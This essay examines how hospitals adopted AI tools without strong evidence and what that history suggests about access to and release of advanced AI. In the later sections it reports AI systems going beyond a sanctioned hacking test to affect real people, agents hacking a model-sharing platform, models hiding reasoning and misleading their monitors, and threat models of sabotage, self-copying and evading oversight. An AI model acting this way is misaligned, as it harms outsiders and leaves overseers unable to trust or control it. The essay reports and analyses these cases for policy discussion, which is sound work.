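Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026 that most studies test AI on past or tightly controlled data, and that a tool can predict accurately without improving care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*. Research funding may also favour new methods over trials in hospitals. A *Nature Medicine* editorial concluded that evidence of value for patients or health systems "remains scarce", according to Tangermann's *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article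 Warning Against Medical AI*. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is often optimistic about medical AI, reached a similar conclusion about language models, according to Marcus's *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*.

Hospitals have adopted AI faster than researchers have tested it. But a lack of trials does not mean a tool is useless, just as small trials of surgical robots could not rule out a benefit.

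### What clearance of an AI device requires

Epic's sepsis model reached hospitals without FDA clearance. The Los Angeles Times (2020) reported that a 2016 law exempts many kinds of medical software from review, including EHRs and tools that help doctors make decisions. Broadly, a decision tool is exempt if it does not analyse images or signals from the body and if doctors can check the reasons for its advice. Ambient scribes generally do not need clearance either, because they write notes rather than diagnose or treat patients. The FDA first authorised an AI tool for diagnosing sepsis, Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024, about six years after hospitals began to use Epic's model.

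Other AI does need the FDA's permission, including most software that reads scans. By the end of 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,400 AI devices, according to Conteh and colleagues. Most took the 510(k) route, which requires the supplier to show that a product is equivalent to an earlier one. For AI that reads scans, the supplier can often do this by running the software on stored images whose diagnoses doctors already know. That shows whether the software finds the disease in those images, but not whether patients do better when a hospital uses it.

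Software also changes after clearance. The FDA now lets suppliers describe planned updates in a "predetermined change control plan" so that they do not need new permission for each one. This gets improvements to patients faster, but it gives hospitals more reason to keep testing the software they use. Conteh and colleagues found that hospitals and regulators underuse monitoring after a tool's release.

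Recalls catch some faults. Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that suppliers had recalled 60 of 950 authorised AI devices, some of them more than once. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices that had no clinical testing. A recall is often a software correction, so it does not show that a patient was harmed. Recalls also depend on someone noticing a fault. A broken scanner is obvious, but when a sepsis model fails to send an alert, the patient's doctor may never know.

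### Who is pushing hospitals to adopt AI?

Hospitals could be adopting unproven AI because of pressure from rivals, suppliers, overworked staff or patients. The evidence is strongest for suppliers, though it points more to convenience than to sales pressure. In the 2024 survey, hospitals that used their EHR supplier's predictive AI were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be using generative AI already, rather than planning to, than hospitals that got predictive AI only from other sources. A hospital can often switch on a tool that is already in its EHR without a separate purchase or much technical work. This doesn't prove that suppliers caused the difference, since hospitals that rely on one supplier may differ in other ways.

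The evidence does not fit well with the idea that hospitals adopt AI to keep up with rivals. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) found that hospitals with few competitors were more likely than others to use generative AI both inside and outside the EHR, but about as likely to use any generative AI. Belonging to a hospital group was associated with greater use on all five of the study's measures. If rivals were the main pressure, hospitals with the most competitors should use AI most. Managers may still copy well-known hospitals elsewhere, which a comparison of local markets would miss.

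Staff shortages and burnout are plausible reasons for hospitals to adopt AI scribes in particular. Everson and colleagues think hospitals expect generative AI to reduce burnout and allow more appointments, and also copy one another, but their survey did not ask about motives. Financial strain may also encourage adoption. LSE's *Health systems are pouring billions into AI* (2026) reports that global investment in health AI exceeded $18 billion in 2025, although most health systems could not say what they wanted to achieve with it.

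The argument that patients pressure hospitals to adopt AI is the weakest. Many people ask chatbots for medical advice, but this does not mean they choose hospitals because those hospitals use AI.

### Refusing a tool and delaying one that works

Some hospitals refuse AI systems that lack evidence from real use. The National Academy of Medicine's *The opportunity cost of market narratives in health care AI* contrasts organisations that did so with others that approved systems broadly, and argues that the first group put patients' outcomes ahead of keeping up with competitors. Adoption surveys do not show how common such refusals are, because a hospital that tested and rejected a tool looks the same as one that never considered it.

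Refusing to use an AI tool can also hurt patients. If COMPOSER really reduces sepsis mortality by 1.9 percentage points, a hospital with 500 sepsis patients a year would lose nine or ten more of them each year it waited to adopt it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research in which each hour's delay in treating sepsis was associated with a 4% rise in mortality.

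A tool with many false alarms can still be worth using. Suppose patients with sepsis have a 10% risk of death with prompt treatment and about 11.2% if treatment starts three hours later. Treating 80 such patients three hours sooner would save about one life. If 13% to 26% of flagged patients have sepsis, as in the 2026 test, staff would have to check roughly 300 to 600 flagged patients to save that life. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes every correct alert leads to treatment three hours earlier, but most hospitals would accept that amount of work.

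A bad tool can also waste more staff time than people expect. Under the original model, Michigan's staff would have had to check 6,971 flagged patients in about ten months. If each check took ten minutes, that would be more than 1,100 hours of doctors' or nurses' time, nearly all of it spent on patients without sepsis. Staff who see many false alarms may also start to ignore the real ones.

### Gathering evidence without a long delay

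A hospital can test an AI tool in stages and stop if it does badly. First, the software scores current patients without showing staff the results, so the test does not affect care. This "silent" test shows how accurate the tool is, and the hospital can use it to set the alert threshold. Next, the hospital turns on the alerts in a few wards at a time, in random order, and compares patients in wards with and without them. If the tool works, every ward eventually gets it. The hospital keeps measuring afterwards and repeats the silent test when the supplier makes a major update.

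Hospitals need to run the silent test first, because it becomes much harder once staff depend on alerts. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions of Epic's model silently, but could not because the hospitals already relied on the model for care.

Small hospitals have too few patients to test most tools well on their own. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 admissions a year and 40 sepsis cases, and a model catches 60% of them. The confidence interval for the true share is

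*0.60 ± 1.96 · √(0.60 × 0.40 / 40)*

which runs from 45% to 75%. After a full year, the hospital could not tell a poor model from a good one. Twenty such hospitals that pooled their data would have 800 cases, and the interval would narrow to between 57% and 63%. A shared service could also employ the analysts that none of them can afford. A pooled average can hide large differences between hospitals, so each one would still need to check that its own alert threshold was reasonable.

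Payers can also require evidence. Medicare sometimes covers a treatment only for patients who join a study. In the 1990s, it did this with a randomised trial of an operation that removes damaged lung tissue in people with emphysema. The trial enrolled 1,218 patients and found no survival benefit overall, but one group with a particular pattern of disease lived longer after surgery, and another was more likely to die. Medicare then covered the operation for the patients it could help.

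This approach would suit AI tools that have their own billing code, because Medicare could withhold the fee. It would have little effect on AI scribes and sepsis models, which hospitals usually buy with their own money. Hospitals could instead write the condition into their contracts for these tools, for example by paying the full price only after a successful silent test.

Accreditation covers a wider range of tools. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. It advises hospitals to check tools for risk and bias and to monitor them, and the two organisations planned a voluntary certification. A voluntary scheme is most likely to attract hospitals that already test their tools. If the checks became compulsory, more hospitals would test their AI, but an independent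 hospital with no analysts might stop using it. Its patients would then be protected from a bad sepsis model but would also lose the benefit of a good one, so compulsory testing would need a shared service that small hospitals could use.

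## What does this history suggest about who gets advanced AI, and how soon it is released?

Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and their successors. If it spreads the way hospital equipment did, the people and organisations with the most money will benefit first, and rivalry will push developers to release systems before anyone has shown them to be safe. Good evidence already supports the prediction about money, although simple AI tools have reached poorer users much faster than scanners or robots did. The prediction about rivalry rests more on what developers' own employees say, and some developers have held models back to their own disadvantage.

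### Will well-resourced users benefit first?

Large, rich hospitals bought surgical robots first, and new heart units mostly opened near existing ones. High fixed costs were part of the reason. If advanced AI is also expensive to use well, or if developers keep it from most people, this history suggests that well-resourced users will again benefit first.

Some evidence seems to point the other way. People need only a phone and an internet connection to use a chatbot, many chatbots are free, and the price of a given level of ability has fallen quickly. Microsoft estimates that 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product between April and June 2026. That is about a billion people, not counting younger or older users.

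The table shows how AI use has grown in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, and the Global South. The 2025 figures come from Microsoft (2026), the early 2026 figures from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, and the latest from *微软报告* (2026), by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points |
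| July–December 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points |

The gap in AI use between North and South has widened in percentage points, but use in the North has stayed at about 1.75 times use in the South. If adoption follows the S-curve, the South would need a little over three years at its recent pace to reach the North's present level, which is short compared with the delays for hospital equipment.

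National income does not explain all the differences in AI use between countries. In early 2026, 23.1% of working-age South Africans used AI, according to IT-Online, compared with 22.5% of Japanese. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) puts Hungary (32.2%) slightly ahead of the United States (31.3%) and Germany (31.1%). Language may matter, since Microsoft links Japan's recent growth to better AI performance in languages other than English. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* also describes differences between states and counties.

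These figures count anyone who used a generative AI product during the period. As in the hospital surveys, they don't separate light from heavy use, so someone who asked a free chatbot one question counts the same as a researcher who runs a team of AI agents all day.

Heavy use of AI is expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI does not pay its own list prices, so an outside laboratory paying them would need a bigger budget than OpenAI to work the same way.

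Falling prices shorten the wait for everyone else. If a kind of use costs *P* today, a user can afford *b*, and the price falls by a factor of *k* each year, the user has to wait

*t = ln(P/b) / ln(k)*

years. Suppose a small clinic can spend $24 a day on work that costs $2,400 today. If prices fall tenfold each year, it waits two years. If they fall threefold, it waits just over four. By then the richest users will probably have moved on to something better, so the clinic can stay behind by the same number of years, as slow hospitals did with heart attack drugs.

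Developers also keep some of their strongest models to themselves. On July 15, 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, used its most capable model only internally, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the company's risk report. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

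These models also help to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A developer's head start could therefore grow, whereas a hospital that bought the first surgical robot in its city gained no advantage in making the next one.

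The prediction therefore holds for intensive use and for the newest models, but much less for basic help from a chatbot. As with medical treatments, how much people lose by getting the technology late depends on what they would have used it for. A patient who wants a diagnosis explained may lose little by using a two-year-old model, but a small drug company could lose its market to a competitor that used a better model first.

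### Does rivalry lead to early release?

The argument about rivalry rests on the claim that hospitals bought robots partly because neighbouring hospitals had, years before a randomised trial compared robotic with open prostate surgery. The evidence for rivalry is weaker for hospital AI, because hospitals with few local competitors were about as likely as others to use generative AI. Hospital history therefore suggests that rivalry can cause early adoption, but not that it always does. We would need evidence about AI developers themselves to know whether rivalry affects them.

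Some of that evidence comes from insiders. Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team and was about to join METR, argues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition makes every leading AI company underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. Mandatory rules would make the most sense if companies found it hard to slow down alone.

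Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees who knew what release would involve feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

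This is evidence of what worried employees expect, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. It does not show that either company has released a model that its own tests found unsafe. A better test would copy the study of neighbouring hospitals and robots. Researchers could check whether a developer becomes more likely to release a model soon after a rival does, and whether it then spends less time on safety testing. It is plausible that rivalry shortens safety work, but the effect has not yet been well measured.

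### Who bears the harm?

A patient harmed in a robotic operation has usually agreed to it and can sue the hospital. Advanced AI can also harm people who never chose to use it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and worked without the safeguards in Anthropic's general-release models, so 21% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. Benton also cites an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

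If outsiders bear most of the harm, a developer can have a financial reason to release a model too early. Suppose a further month of testing lowers the chance of an accident by *Δp*, and the accident would cost *H* in total. The developer would pay a share *h* of that cost and loses *G* in profit by waiting. It gains financially from waiting only if

*h · Δp · H > G*

Society gains if *Δp · H* is larger than *B*, the total benefit that everyone, including the developer, loses during the month.

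Suppose a month of testing makes a hypothetical $100 billion accident one percentage point less likely. Testing then saves $1 billion on average, so if the model would have brought $600 million of benefits in that month, society should wait. But if the developer would pay only 10% of the damage, waiting saves it $100 million on average and costs it, say, $300 million in lost profit. Competition makes this worse by raising *G*, because customers who go to a rival during the month may not come back. Those customers are like the patients whom hospitals take from each other.

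### Can anyone observe whether a model is safe?

Patients cannot easily judge surgery, but researchers eventually can by counting deaths and complications. They cannot do this for an AI catastrophe that has not happened, so they have to infer the risk from a model's abilities, its behaviour in tests and the developer's safeguards.

Measuring a model's abilities is already difficult. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its own hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. METR judged from other evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

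Behaviour is even harder to judge, because a model may act differently when observed. The central claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately evade the company's oversight. Much of the rest of the report depends on this claim, because seeing no bad behaviour is reassuring if a model could not hide it.

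Suppose the chance that a model has a serious hidden problem is *q* before monitoring, and monitoring would reveal such a problem with probability *d*. If monitoring finds nothing, the remaining chance is

*q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)*

If *q* is 10%, a clean record lowers the chance to about 1% with good monitoring (*d* = 90%), but only to about 7% with poor monitoring (*d* = 30%). A clean record is therefore much weaker evidence if the model can hide what it is doing. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for their monitors, which would lower *d*.

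In October, METR staff reviewed Anthropic's argument. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) was probably low as of July. This was mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their reassurance weakens as models improve, and by November the employees who spoke to Mills were describing much stronger models.

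Outsiders also see only part of the evidence. In METR's November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. A hospital can keep its records private too, but a rival gains little by reading them. AI developers have a legitimate competitive reason for secrecy, but it makes their safety claims harder to check.

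### Who can refuse?

A regulator, a payer, a hospital or a doctor could each stop a surgical robot from reaching a patient, even if none of them demanded a trial. A developer of advanced AI usually decides largely on its own whether to release a model. Customers can decline to buy it, but the people whose systems an AI agent might attack have no say.

Outside evaluators can publicly disagree with a developer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but criticism was published without redactions.

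An evaluator still cannot stop a release. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, that METR has too few staff, and that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The main difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. An evaluator like METR is closer to a researcher whom a hospital invites to test its sepsis model, because the hospital can keep using the model even if the researcher finds that it does badly.

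### Evidence of restraint

Developers sometimes slow down. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed the first stage of training a recent model to improve security, and that it may slow down "even when it costs us". OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both companies have a reputation to protect, but a delay puts a company at a real disadvantage when rivals are close.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Amodei and the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin over Anthropic's record. Amodei's examples of costly choices include delaying Mythos, adding strict safeguards against biological weapons and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's examples of racing include $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up research, and a revised safety policy that dropped commitments to slow down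 or stop unilaterally. Amodei regards the deals and research spending as ordinary business, and says the company needed more flexibility in its safety policy. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

The restraint is evidence against the simplest version of the arms race, in which every company releases as soon as releasing is profitable. The dropped commitments fit the arms race better. A promise to stop even if rivals continue is the hardest kind to keep, because the company that stops loses customers. Amodei also argues that a safety-minded company has more influence if it stays at the frontier. That may be true, but it gives the company a reason to keep up with its rivals whatever they do, so outsiders cannot easily tell this strategy from ordinary competition.

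### Proposals for sharing the benefits

If rich users and developers gain most from advanced AI, they could share the money, the technology or both. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. The expected cost of committing early is low, because no company yet knows whether it will earn such profits. The main objection is that the commitment could be hard to enforce, since a company that rich might move its profits elsewhere or fight the agreement in court.

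In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that the US government take 2.5% of large companies' market value each year in shares, tax land at the same rate, and pay the proceeds to every adult citizen. Governments can enforce a tax more easily than a promise. But companies could move abroad to avoid it, and a national fund would send nothing to the countries where the fewest people use AI.

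Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would voluntarily put 5% of its shares into a fund, subject to stockholders' approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The money could go to nonprofits or directly to particular groups, such as workers who lose income because of AI.

For a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion, the first 5% would be worth $50 billion. If the company's value rose by half and the board added the 2%, the fund would hold $105 billion. That would be enough for a single payment of about $20 to each of the world's 5.3 billion working-age people, or $10,500 to each of ten million displaced workers. A fund of this size could therefore help particular groups a great deal but do little about inequality between countries.

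The fund's weakest points are control and incentives. It will be a company wholly owned by Anthropic, and nobody has yet decided who will receive the money or how the fund will be run, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026). Its value rises with Anthropic's, so the people it supports would gain financially from faster growth, even if slower releases would be safer.

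Companies can also share access directly. OpenAI is giving 100,000 academic researchers free use of its most advanced ChatGPT models. Free access cannot give all of them the kind of use that OpenAI's own staff have. If each researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, the total would cost $240 million a day at list prices. Free licences alone could therefore repeat the weakness of the subsidies for electronic records, which gave small hospitals the software but not the same ability to use it.

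### When wider access and slower release conflict

The two aims conflict when a model would help many people at once and its developer must release it to everyone or to nobody. If an AI tool would prevent deaths from sepsis, each month of delay leads to more deaths, and the poorest patients may have the fewest alternatives. A long delay for everyone can then do more harm than a small risk of an accident.

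When people lack access to models that are already public, better internet connections, lower prices and support for more languages would help them without speeding up the release of the next model. A developer can also release a strong model in stages. Mills describes one option, in which companies keep their most capable models to themselves and offer outsiders products built on them for business, science and mathematics. This would spread some of the benefits while keeping the models' more dangerous abilities from most users, but the companies would decide which uses to allow.

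Keeping a model entirely internal may serve neither aim, because the developer gets the benefits while many of the risks remain. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In its risk report, the company judges that customers' use of its models is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than its own use. The dangers it examines include a model that sabotages safety research, copies itself to outside computers or plants flaws in its successors. A slowdown that covered only public releases would leave those dangers in place and widen the gap between developers and everyone else. To reduce the dangers, a slowdown would also have to cover training and internal use.

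### One fault, many users

The comparison with hospitals is least reliable for large accidents. A surgeon's mistake with a robot harms one patient, and other hospitals can learn from it. Copies of an AI model have the same faults, so a fault can appear everywhere at once.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each face a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals have one, and the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies from year to year, is

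*√(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3*

If all 1,000 hospitals use one model that has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere, the average is still ten failures a year. But in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other all 1,000 fail together, so no hospital can learn from earlier failures elsewhere. Hospitals might also have no working alternative to switch to, and they could learn little about the risk from a good safety record over several years.

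This contrast has exceptions. A design fault could affect every da Vinci robot, since one company makes them all. A shared model can also fail differently in different places, as Epic's sepsis model did. The supplier of a shared model can correct a fault everywhere in a day, but not if users can download the model and run it themselves, because the developer cannot then withdraw it.

Staged release brings back some of the protection that hospitals had, but it misses rare faults. If a fault appears once in every million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is

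*1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ*

A trial with 100,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of finding a fault that occurs once in a million conversations. After a general release with 100 million conversations a day, the fault would appear about 100 times on the first day.
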